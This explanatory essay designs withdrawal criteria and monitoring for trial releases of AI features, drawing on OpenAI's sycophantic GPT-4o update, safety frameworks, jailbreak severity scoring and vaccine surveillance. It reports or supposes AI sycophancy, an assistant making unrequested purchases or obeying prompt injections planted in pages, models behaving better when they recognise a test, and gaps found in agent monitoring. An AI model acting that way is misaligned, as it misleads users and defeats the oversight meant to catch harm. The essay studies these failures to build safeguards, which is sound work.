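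OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024. For each one, it tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. In the final stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen cases where a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

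Before release, each update went through several kinds of testing:

- Offline evaluations measured performance on fixed sets of problems, covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress.
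- In A/B tests, a small number of users received the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those of other users.

OpenAI's offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing that risk for a while, but none of the launch tests measured it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

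The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few experts. It based its decision on the metrics, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Those numbers were also less independent than they looked, because OpenAI had both trained and tested the model partly on thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery, the training will encourage the model to flatter, and flattery will also raise its test scores.

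The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday the 25th. OpenAI watched the feedback over the next two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday the 28th it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Everyone was exposed for roughly four days, with a partial remedy for the last day and a half.

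A criterion based on user satisfaction would not have stopped the launch, since the update passed on that measure, but a sycophancy test probably would have. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same prompts, in which users state false beliefs or announce reckless plans, and blocked the launch if the new version endorsed clearly more of those beliefs and plans. Neither post reports how the April version did on such a test, so this is a guess. But the change was obvious within days of ordinary use, so a reasonable test should have detected it.

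Somebody would have had to think of that test beforehand. A more general rule, which needs less foresight, is that if two expert testers independently report a change that no existing test measures, the launch waits until someone has measured it. On OpenAI's account, this rule would very likely have held back the April update. It would also hold back some harmless updates, because experienced testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many of them, but a week's delay to a new personality seems a minor drawback.

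A withdrawal rule could have shortened the exposure after launch. Suppose OpenAI had read a random sample of each day's complaints and committed to restoring the previous version if the share about the model's manner doubled. If Saturday's complaints had triggered the rule, a rollback starting that evening would have finished on Sunday evening, cutting the exposure from four days to about two. The rule could hardly have cut it much further, because the rollback itself took a day. The prompt change was faster, so it is a good candidate for the automatic first step.

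Keeping the update at 10% of users for a week would have limited the number of people affected. But a small test had already produced good results, and a longer one with the same measurements might have produced more of them.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and made-up facts as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would add sycophancy tests, improve its other tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes run an "alpha" phase for volunteers. It would check more carefully whether models follow its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants them to behave. It would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. In the shorter post, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer several default personalities.

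The changes are sensible, and the company was unusually candid about its mistake. But nearly all the changes concern what happens before a launch. Neither post specifies what would lead to the next rollback or how soon it would begin, so both would again depend on somebody's judgement over a weekend.

### What the frontier safety frameworks require

The obvious place to look for withdrawal criteria is in companies' frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contained conditions for halting deployment plans, which METR describes as commitments to stop deploying models if dangerous capabilities emerge before suitable protections are ready.

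The table gives Anthropic's wording from July 2026 and the other companies' wording as METR quoted it in December 2025.

| Framework | Operative words | What they apply to | Duty or option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Models that can automate AI research, in two competitive situations | Conditional duty |
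| Anthropic, the same policy | "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | Other cases | Option |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the risks are sufficiently small | Release | Duty |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Levels at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" without mitigation | Dangerous capabilities | A definition, with no action attached |
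| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | "we will stop development" | Models at the critical threshold whose risks Meta cannot mitigate | Duty |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize" | Malicious use and loss of control | Option |

None of these clauses clearly requires a company to withdraw a model it has already released. OpenAI's comes closest. If the company learned a month after a launch that a model had reached the High threshold, a strict reader could argue that continuing to serve the model counts as deploying it. But the framework calls for safeguards "before they are deployed", which suggests that the clause is about launches. This gap matters because companies typically keep evaluating models after release and may well find a problem.

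Anthropic's conditional duty to delay applies only to what it calls highly capable models, which could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or would double the pace of AI progress. Even then, the company promises to delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that all competitors with one can make a strong case for its safety. In all other cases, Anthropic may pause but has not promised to. The word "delay" also fits a planned launch better than a service that is already running.

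Anthropic's earlier policy went further. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still had a section headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", which the February 2026 rewrite removed.

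Anthropic's reason was that one developer's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". They pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and accepted that the company was responsible for making it seem more binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that nothing now ensures that Anthropic stays physically able to pause or restrict a model, and worried that it might therefore not consider doing so.

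Anthropic's argument is weak for an ordinary feature, whatever its merits for catastrophic risk. If the invented company makes its assistant ask before every purchase, some users may switch to a more reckless competitor, but the company is still responsible for the purchases its own product makes. Frameworks like these deal with severe risks such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, so they would not cover such purchases anyway.

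California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, may discourage firmer wording because it requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. A company's lawyers might reasonably prefer "may" to "will" in the framework, since "may" is easier to comply with.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

A company could not sensibly promise to withdraw a model whenever somebody finds a jailbreak. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so under such a promise no model would stay on the market for long. The criterion has to distinguish a jailbreak that produces a mildly unsuitable answer from one that gives a criminal expert help with hacking.

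In June 2026, after a reported jailbreak had led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, Anthropic proposed a way to do this. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence. The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
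- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

In a more detailed draft in July, Anthropic named the scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Assessors add up the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets zero for breadth, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero for discoverability.

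Assessors can raise the level set by the total, for instance if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it. I would include this rule in any withdrawal criterion, because the usual danger is that a company finds reasons not to act.

The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. Before the flaw became public in December 2021, a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been severe, because no other tool could do so. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. SecurityBrief UK noted in its report on the draft that this moving baseline matters when judging whether a jailbreak creates new risk.

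It also creates a problem for anyone who ties a withdrawal to the scale. Suppose a company promises to restrict its model at CJS-3, and a competitor then releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The jailbreak's level falls, and the company no longer has to act, even though its own model can do as much damage as before. Each company's restriction might achieve little while the other model remains available, but if every company reasons this way, none of them will restrict its model.

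The scale covers only the measurement and the threshold. For the most severe class, Anthropic also specified an action, to begin deploying mitigations at once, but a mitigation can be much less than a withdrawal. A good criterion would be met long before Anthropic's example of that class, in which somebody is already using a jailbreak to devastate power grids or banking systems.

Someone also has to find the jailbreaks and report them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 as unusually open. Researchers can submit findings without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish them after coordinating the timing, and tell other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

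In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a later version of the scale as a rating system for the whole industry. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. It is based on CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. A CVSS score does not oblige anyone to fix a flaw, but many organisations set their own repair deadlines for each range of scores. AI companies could set similar deadlines for fixing jailbreaks.

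### Gaming and unforeseen harm

Critics of fixed thresholds argue that staff will game them. A team that loses its feature at the third unrequested purchase has a strong incentive to classify that purchase as a misunderstanding. The team can also train the model to pass a particular test without improving its behavior elsewhere. The GPT-4o update was a mild case of this, though nobody was trying to cheat.

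The company can make the withdrawal criteria harder to game by having someone outside the product team count confirmed cases. It can also keep some test cases out of training and replace them regularly, and pair measurements that are hard to manipulate at the same time. For example, if confirmed cases fall while refund requests rise, someone is probably misclassifying cases. A team could still game these criteria, but it could game a vague promise much more easily, because nobody could show that the team had broken it.

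The stronger complaint is that thresholds cover only harms that somebody predicted. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, saying they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". It now argues case by case that a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold. This is reasonable for severe risks, where the best tests change every few months.

Fixed rules do let people tell when someone has broken them. In the same month, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of evaluations three days after the end of its three-month interval, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal, said the extra days had improved the tests, and extended the interval to six months. People can disagree about whether this was sensible or convenient, but there would have been no missed deadline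 to discuss if the policy had only required evaluations "regularly".

A trial can use fixed thresholds for the harms its designers expect and an open clause for the rest. The clause might require a review within 24 hours, led by someone outside the product team, of any serious harm the thresholds don't cover. Unease among expert testers should also be grounds for a review, even if they can't yet explain what bothers them.

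The company should also set rules for changing the criteria. Anthropic's board approves changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect. Anthropic could therefore relax a commitment on the day that commitment would have begun to constrain it. A stricter rule is practical for a trial lasting a few weeks. The company running the trial may tighten the criteria at any time, but a looser criterion applies only to the next trial.

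### Three criteria for the browser assistant

The numbers in the following table are illustrative. A report is credible if the session log shows the action the user complains about. Staff can check this in minutes.

| Part | Memory | Tool use | Autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The assistant gives a stored detail to a website or person the user did not choose | Text planted in a page or email makes the assistant send, delete or submit something | The assistant buys something the user did not ask for |
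| Threshold | One credible report involving passwords, health or money, or five of any kind | One credible report, or success for more than 1% of newly written attacks on dummy accounts | Three credible reports, or one involving more than $500 |
| Period | Any seven days | The whole trial for reports, and each weekly test for dummy accounts | Any seven days |
| Automatic action | Stop using stored memories and preserve them for investigation | Limit the assistant to reading pages and writing drafts | Ask the user before every purchase |
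| Deadline | Four hours after the threshold is met | One hour | Four hours |
| Who decides what follows | Head of safety or a named deputy, within three days; otherwise the restriction stays | The same | The same |
| Published | Everything | Everything except the attacks | Everything |

The deadline for tool use is the shortest because one planted instruction can affect everyone who opens the same page, and nobody can unsend the emails. The 1% limit on test attacks is fairly generous, given that Anthropic called a success rate of about 1% a meaningful risk for its own browser extension. Although the company preserves stored memories for its investigation, users should be able to delete their own.

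All three criteria depend heavily on how many faults become known. An assistant might make about ten unrequested purchases a day during the trial. If every affected user complained, the third report would arrive after about seven hours. If only one in 20 complained, it would take six days on average. If one in 100 did, users would send fewer than three reports in most weeks, and the trial would continue while the assistant made about 70 unrequested purchases a week.

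## Sizing the trial and watching for harm

A withdrawal criterion does nothing if the trial is too small for the harm to occur, or if the harm occurs and nobody notices. The company can estimate both risks before the first session, mostly with simple arithmetic.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a fault strikes each session independently with probability p. The chance that n sessions all pass without it is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find the highest rate that could still plausibly produce a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

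e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

After n sessions without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a serious complication with a procedure. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without one can rule out only complication rates above about 3%.

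The invented browser assistant accumulates sessions much faster. At 100,000 trial sessions a day, a harm that occurs in 1 session in 100,000 happens about once a day, and the chance of at least one case within three days is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. If no case occurs in those three days, the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. Thirty days without a case lower that bound to 1 in a million. But the assistant would have 10 million sessions a day at full release, so even a month without a case in the trial is compatible with ten cases a day afterwards.

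To rule out a harm that occurs more than once in a billion sessions, the company would need 3 billion sessions without it. The trial would take 30,000 days, or about 82 years, to reach that number. Full release would take 300 days, but it would include the whole public in the experiment, and the company would probably change the model several times before it ended. A trial therefore cannot show that a feature is free of very rare catastrophes. For those, the company needs either a limit that makes the harm impossible, such as a cap on spending, or a convincing argument based on how the system works.

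The rule also assumes that sessions are independent, which is often false. If the same 20,000 people account for the 100,000 daily sessions all month, a fault that depends on the person, such as one triggered by an unusual bank or a rare language, has only 20,000 chances to appear. If it never appears, the trial shows only that it affects fewer than about 1 person in 6,700, however long the trial lasts.

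*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, deals with a similar problem in A/B tests. The same people come back day after day, so each extra day adds less information than a day of new users would. The paper calculates how many independent days t days of data are equivalent to by dividing t² by the sum of all the entries in the t × t matrix of correlations between days. If the correlation between any two different days is 0.1, then 14 days are equivalent to 196 ÷ 32.2, or about six, independent days. No number of extra days would bring the total to ten.

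### Telling a doubled rate from a normal one

Many harms occur even without the new feature. People forget what they asked for and complain about purchases they did request, so the company needs to know whether the feature has made such complaints more common. For example, the feature might double the rate from one complaint per 100,000 sessions to two. In a group the size of the trial, that would be an increase from one complaint a day to two.

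Over nine days, the company would expect 9 complaints if nothing had changed and 18 if the rate had doubled. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so a count that averages 9 will quite often come out at 6 or 12 by chance. If the company sets the alarm at 15 or more complaints, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%, and the chance of catching a real doubling (the test's power) is about 79%.

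The next table shows the same calculation for a larger and a smaller increase.

| True rate compared with normal | Length of trial | Complaints expected at the normal rate | Complaints expected at the higher rate | Alarm at | False alarm | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3 days | 3 | 9 | 7 | 3% | 79% |
| 2 times | 9 days | 9 | 18 | 15 | 4% | 79% |
| 1.5 times | 30 days | 30 | 45 | 40 | 5% | 79% |

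A 10% increase in harm would take more than a year and a half to detect. A month-long trial can expose a large increase but will usually miss a slight one, which may still hurt a lot of people across 10 million sessions a day.

A larger trial would reveal the doubled rate sooner, but it would still take about 18 cases to recognise it. Those cases would occur over nine days among 1% of users, or in a little over two hours among all users. A smaller trial reduces the harm done while the company responds. If the company needs four hours to restrict the feature, about 33 more cases occur at full release, while the 1% trial has roughly a one in three chance of a single extra case. If it needs a day, 200 more cases occur at full release and two in the trial. A company that can't act quickly should therefore run a smaller trial and accept that it will take longer.

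### How much the monitoring catches

The calculations so far assume that the company detects every event. If its monitoring catches only a share s of them, the rule-of-three bound becomes 3/(s × n), and every waiting time is multiplied by 1/s. With one event in five caught, the three days for a new harm become 15, and the nine days for a doubled rate become 45. At that detection rate, a month without a detected case is compatible with 50 cases a day at full release.

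*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise clinical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before taking a report of zero events seriously. Harms can be so under-reported that *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests checking how safe a drug would look if the true number of cases were up to ten times the number observed.

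The company can estimate s by testing its own monitoring. Staff could use dummy accounts to stage 100 sessions in which the assistant does something wrong, mix them with real sessions, and count how many of the staged sessions reviewers notice. If reviewers notice 20, the true share is probably between 13% and 29%. This estimate is likely to be too high, because staff will mostly stage faults they already know to look for.

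Users, random audits and software all miss different problems. Users rarely notice leaks of their data. Reviewers who read 1,000 random sessions a day will probably find a fault that affects 1 session in 1,000 within three days, but they would need 300 days to be as likely to find one that affects 1 in 100,000. Software can read every session, but if it wrongly flags 1 harmless session in 1,000, reviewers will get 100 false flags for each real case of the rarer fault and may start to dismiss flags without looking.

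Monitoring can also have gaps that its owner doesn't know about. In their report for METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

### Looking more than once

The nine-day test allows for a single look at the data, on the ninth day. Any sensible safety team would check the count sooner, but each extra check adds to the risk of a false alarm, and a team that checks often enough will eventually get one by chance.

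Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how repeated looks at the data raise the risk of a false positive. Suppose researchers compare two equally good treatments, test the accumulating results at the 5% level, and stop as soon as they find a significant difference. They will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time with one look, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. The rate for five looks is lower than the 23% for five separate experiments because successive looks at one experiment share most of their data.

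Cancer researchers at the time normally checked a trial's results repeatedly while it was running. In Pocock's survey of 40 trials, researchers examined interim results in 33. But of the 38 trials for which they answered a question about stopping early, 22 had no rule for it.

The criterion for unrequested purchases, three credible reports in any seven days, has the same problem. Suppose an assistant works properly, but its users send one mistaken but credible report every ten days on average. The chance of three or more reports in a given week is then about 3%. The chance of this happening in at least one of four separate weeks is 13%, and it is higher still when the rule covers every possible run of seven days. That seems acceptable for this feature, since a false alarm means a few days of confirming purchases.

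The standard correction is a group-sequential design, in which researchers decide in advance how often they will look at the data and require stronger evidence at each look than they would for a single test. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, Pocock requires significance at the 1.58% level at each of five looks, or roughly the 1% level at each of ten. He applied the five-look rule to a lymphoma trial. At the last look, one drug combination was ahead by a margin that would have passed an ordinary 5% test but did not pass at 1.58%, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

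Another common design, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, requires very strong evidence to stop a trial early and less at later looks. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial in intensive care, set significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37% for its three looks. The extra looks raised the number of patients needed only from 546 to 560. The design suits trials that aim to prove a benefit, but a company watching for harm should be wary of it, because it makes withdrawal hardest in the first days, when it would spare the most people.

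Software companies often prefer to watch results continuously. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed p-values that remain valid whenever the experimenter stops. Perini and colleagues consider this approach too cautious for an experiment with a deadline, since it reserves part of the permitted error for days after the experiment has ended. In their design, Meta checks each experiment daily from the fifth day and estimates the probability that the experiment will pass its usual final test. The product launches if that probability is high enough, and the experiment ends if it is low enough. On about 2,000 past experiments, this cut the average length from 14 days to eight. The design allowed 10% false positives, and the experiments measured a product metric rather than harm.

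The paper's warning about delay may be its most useful part for a trial release. Staff who receive a signal to stop often wait for more data to "further validate" the result. If the signal was to abandon the product, waiting gives a failing product more chances to pass by luck, and the promised error rate no longer holds. Perini and colleagues want software to carry out the decision, with exceptions only for data faults defined beforehand. The risk of delay is another reason to make the first restriction automatic once a feature meets a withdrawal criterion.

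### RotaShield

Vaccine regulators faced all of these problems at once in 1999. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children, and at the time it killed about 600,000 a year worldwide, though only 20 to 40 of them in the United States. The United States licensed Wyeth's rotavirus vaccine, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998.

An early sign of trouble had appeared in the studies done for the licence. Intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it, developed in 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants, compared with 1 of 4,633 infants in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, about two cases would have been expected among the vaccinated infants, but the difference was not statistically significant. The manufacturer listed the condition on the package insert as a possible side effect, and government advisers recommended watching for it.

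By 7 July 1999, a national system for voluntary reports had received 15 reports of intussusception, after an estimated 1.5 million vaccine doses. All the infants recovered, but eight needed surgery to free the bowel and one lost part of it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention calculated in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* that 14 to 16 cases would occur by chance alone in the week after a dose. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within that week, so the reports alone did not show more cases than chance would produce.

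CDC was worried anyway, because doctors report only some of the cases they see. It also had early results from two other sources. At the health plan Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, the age-adjusted rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, all five vaccinated infants with the condition had developed it within two weeks of a dose, and the rate in the first week was close to Kaiser's. None of the three sources was conclusive, but all suggested that the vaccine might raise the risk.

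CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The delay would do little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and better data would arrive within months. Wyeth stopped distribution at the same time and withdrew the vaccine in October. A week later, the government's advisory committee concluded that the vaccine did increase the risk and withdrew its recommendation.

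Later studies estimated that the risk was more than 20 times normal from 3 to 14 days after vaccination, according to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013). Most cases had therefore probably gone unreported. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose.

The pause was a good decision on weak evidence. CDC would have seen nothing unusual if it had trusted the voluntary reports, and infants would have gone on receiving the vaccine for months if it had insisted on statistical significance. But CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* said the decision might not suit countries where rotavirus does much more damage. A vaccine that rarely blocks the bowel may still save many lives where the disease kills large numbers of children, so the same harm rate can justify withdrawal in one place and not in another. For the next rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, CDC could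 examine a trial of 71,725 infants (Damlo, 2007, *CDC Reports on Postmarketing Safety of the Rotateq Vaccine*), nearly five times as many as in RotaShield's studies.

### The weekly watch on vaccines

Because of RotaShield and the delayed withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx, US agencies decided to look for harm every week instead of waiting for reports. CDC already had access to the records of several large health plans, and in 2005 it began routinely using them to compare the number of cases after a new vaccine with the number expected.

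The first statistical test had an odd defect, which Davis describes. It required researchers to choose in advance how large an increase they were looking for. When they looked for a doubled risk from one new vaccine, the test raised an alarm, but when they looked for a 20% increase, it found no added risk. The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved this with a version that estimates the increase from the data. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give its formula. If c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected at the normal rate, then whenever c is larger than μ the score is

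c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

The score measures how much better the observed rate explains the cases than the normal rate does. Monitoring ends with an alarm if the score reaches a critical value, or without an alarm if μ first reaches a limit set at the start. The critical value keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% over the whole period, no matter how often anyone checks the data.

The browser assistant is expected to draw one complaint per day of the trial. With a limit of 20 days, the critical value is 3.63, so the test would signal harm at 5 complaints on the first day, a total of 13 by the end of the fifth, or 19 by the end of the ninth. The test with a single look on day nine needed only 15 complaints, but it could not stop the trial earlier. The table compares the two methods when the complaint rate doubles.

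| Method | Longest possible wait | Chance of an alarm | Average wait when there is an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One look on day nine | 9 days | 79% | 9 days |
| Continuous, limit of 10 days | 10 days | 69% | 4.1 days |
| Continuous, limit of 20 days | 20 days | 92% | 7.0 days |

The 20-day version is better on both counts if the company can accept the extra days when nothing happens. Ignoring alarms based on fewer than three cases improves it slightly, to 94% and 6.6 days. None of this is needed for a harm so serious that one case should stop the trial.

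The alarms remain unreliable even after correcting for repeated looks. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years of the weekly monitoring, which covered five vaccines and five to seven possible harms for each. The monitoring produced ten alarms, of which one led to a change in national vaccination policy and nine were false. Some of the false alarms were due to chance, but others came from poor estimates of the normal rate, unsuitable comparison groups or changes in how doctors recorded diagnoses.

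An AI company could easily make the same mistakes. If it adds a "report a problem" button halfway through the trial, complaints will rise even though the assistant has not changed. The best protection is a comparison group of similar users who have the button but not the new feature. The company should also count how many different harms it is monitoring. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The company should therefore investigate alarms quickly, not ignore them.

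### What the numbers miss

**Slow harms** can go undetected in a trial of any size. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers at Pfizer, argues that rapid monitoring suits vaccines because most of their side effects appear soon after a dose. It is much less suited to kidney damage or cancer, which can take months or years to appear. An AI assistant might slowly make its users worse at managing their own affairs, or act in December on a false detail that a malicious page planted in its memory in June. If new users join evenly throughout a 30-day trial, the company will have watched them for an average of only 15 days by the end. Adding more users doesn't lengthen that average, so the company has to follow the early ones for longer, as confirmatory drug trials do with patients, and compare them with people who never had the feature.

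Volunteers often differ from later users. Gandhi and colleagues give the example of the shingles vaccine Shingrix. Early monitoring found a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but this did not persist as more people received the vaccine. They note that early recipients tend to be at higher risk. With AI features, early users may well be at lower risk. People who sign up to test a browser assistant probably know more than most about what can go wrong and are quicker to stop it. Choosing trial users at random from everyone who would get the feature removes much of this bias. Some may remain, because the company should still ask for consent, and those who refuse may differ from those who accept.

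Random selection doesn't help with attackers, who choose their targets. Few criminals will plant instructions in web pages for an assistant with 100,000 sessions a day, but many more might for one with 10 million. The rule of three assumes that the rate of harm stays the same after the trial, but there is good reason to expect the rate from prompt injection to rise. Attacks written by paid testers are therefore better evidence of this risk than a month without incidents among real users.

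**Satisfaction scores** can rise because of a fault, as they did in the A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. An assistant that never asks for confirmation may get better ratings than a careful one until it buys the wrong thing. A larger trial measures the misleading score more precisely, which gives the company more confidence in it. The company should measure the harm separately, for instance by asking a random sample of users a week later whether they still approve of what the assistant did.

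**Models that recognise a test** may behave better during it than afterwards. If a model can tell that a dummy account's mail is invented, ten million clean sessions on such accounts provide almost no evidence about how it will behave on real ones. A trial with real users partly solves this because their tasks are genuine, but the model may still recognise the trial, especially if its instructions mention a beta or describe the monitoring. The company can leave out such details and make its dummy accounts more realistic. A capable enough model might still notice the difference, and the counts would then look the same as those of a safe feature.

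## Setting an end date: lessons from sunset clauses

Withdrawal criteria cover features that clearly go wrong. Many trials will end without such a clear result, and what happens then depends on the expiry default, which is the outcome if nobody makes a decision. In most software, the feature stays. Legislators have more experience with the opposite default, because they sometimes add a sunset clause to a law so that it lapses on a set date unless they renew it.

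Opponents of a permanent US law need both chambers of Congress, and usually the president, to repeal it. If the law has a sunset clause, its supporters need the same approval to renew it. A sunset clause can therefore end a law that would otherwise have stayed in force, even if nobody changes their mind about it.

The legal scholar Jacob Gersen, in *Temporary Legislation* (2007), argues for a presumption in favour of temporary laws when a government responds to a newly recognised risk, because legislators know little at first and can expect to learn more. Quasi-option value rests on the same reasoning. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation, which applies a temporary rule to only some people or places so that the government can compare them with the rest. A trial release that limits both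 time and users is closer to experimental legislation.

### What happened when the dates arrived

Legislatures usually renew laws that have an end date. The Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and extended the other two. The next table covers one of those two and four other well-known temporary measures. It counts every extension, including some that lasted only days.

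| Measure | First end date | Extensions and revivals | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 215 of the Patriot Act (business records) | December 2005 | 9 | Lapsed in March 2020 |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | December 2012 | 7 | Lapsed in June 2026, though collection continues |
| US ban on assault weapons | September 2004 | 0 | Lapsed on that date |
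| US tax credit for research | December 1985 | 16 | Permanent since 2015 |
| EU exception for scanning private messages | August 2024 | 2 | In force until April 2028 |

These measures are well known largely because people fought over them, so the table probably overstates how often sunset clauses end a measure. Even among these measures, only the weapons ban ended on its original date.

Section 215 let the FBI obtain business records for intelligence investigations, and the National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The end date was most useful in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. Congress let the section lapse briefly and then revived it with a ban on bulk collection. The final lapse came in 2020, because both chambers had voted for renewal but never agreed on a text. It achieved less, since the agency had already shut down what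 remained of its phone-records programme.

Section 702 lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Congress made 56 changes to the law when it renewed it in 2024. Two years later, supporters and critics disagreed about what the numbers showed, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit* (2026). In April 2026 Congress extended the law by ten days and then by about six weeks. It passed the second extension hours before the deadline, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

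The law lapsed on 12 June, for reasons that had little to do with how well it worked. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support had collapsed after President Trump picked a loyalist mortgage official to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. The surveillance has continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued before the lapse remain in force until they expire, which Sledge says will be on 17 March 2027. Some senior Democrats want to restore the law before then, and Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to do so through the annual defence bill.

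An activity can continue for nine months after the law that permitted it expires. A company that sets an end date for an AI feature similarly has to decide whether tasks its users have already scheduled can run after that date.

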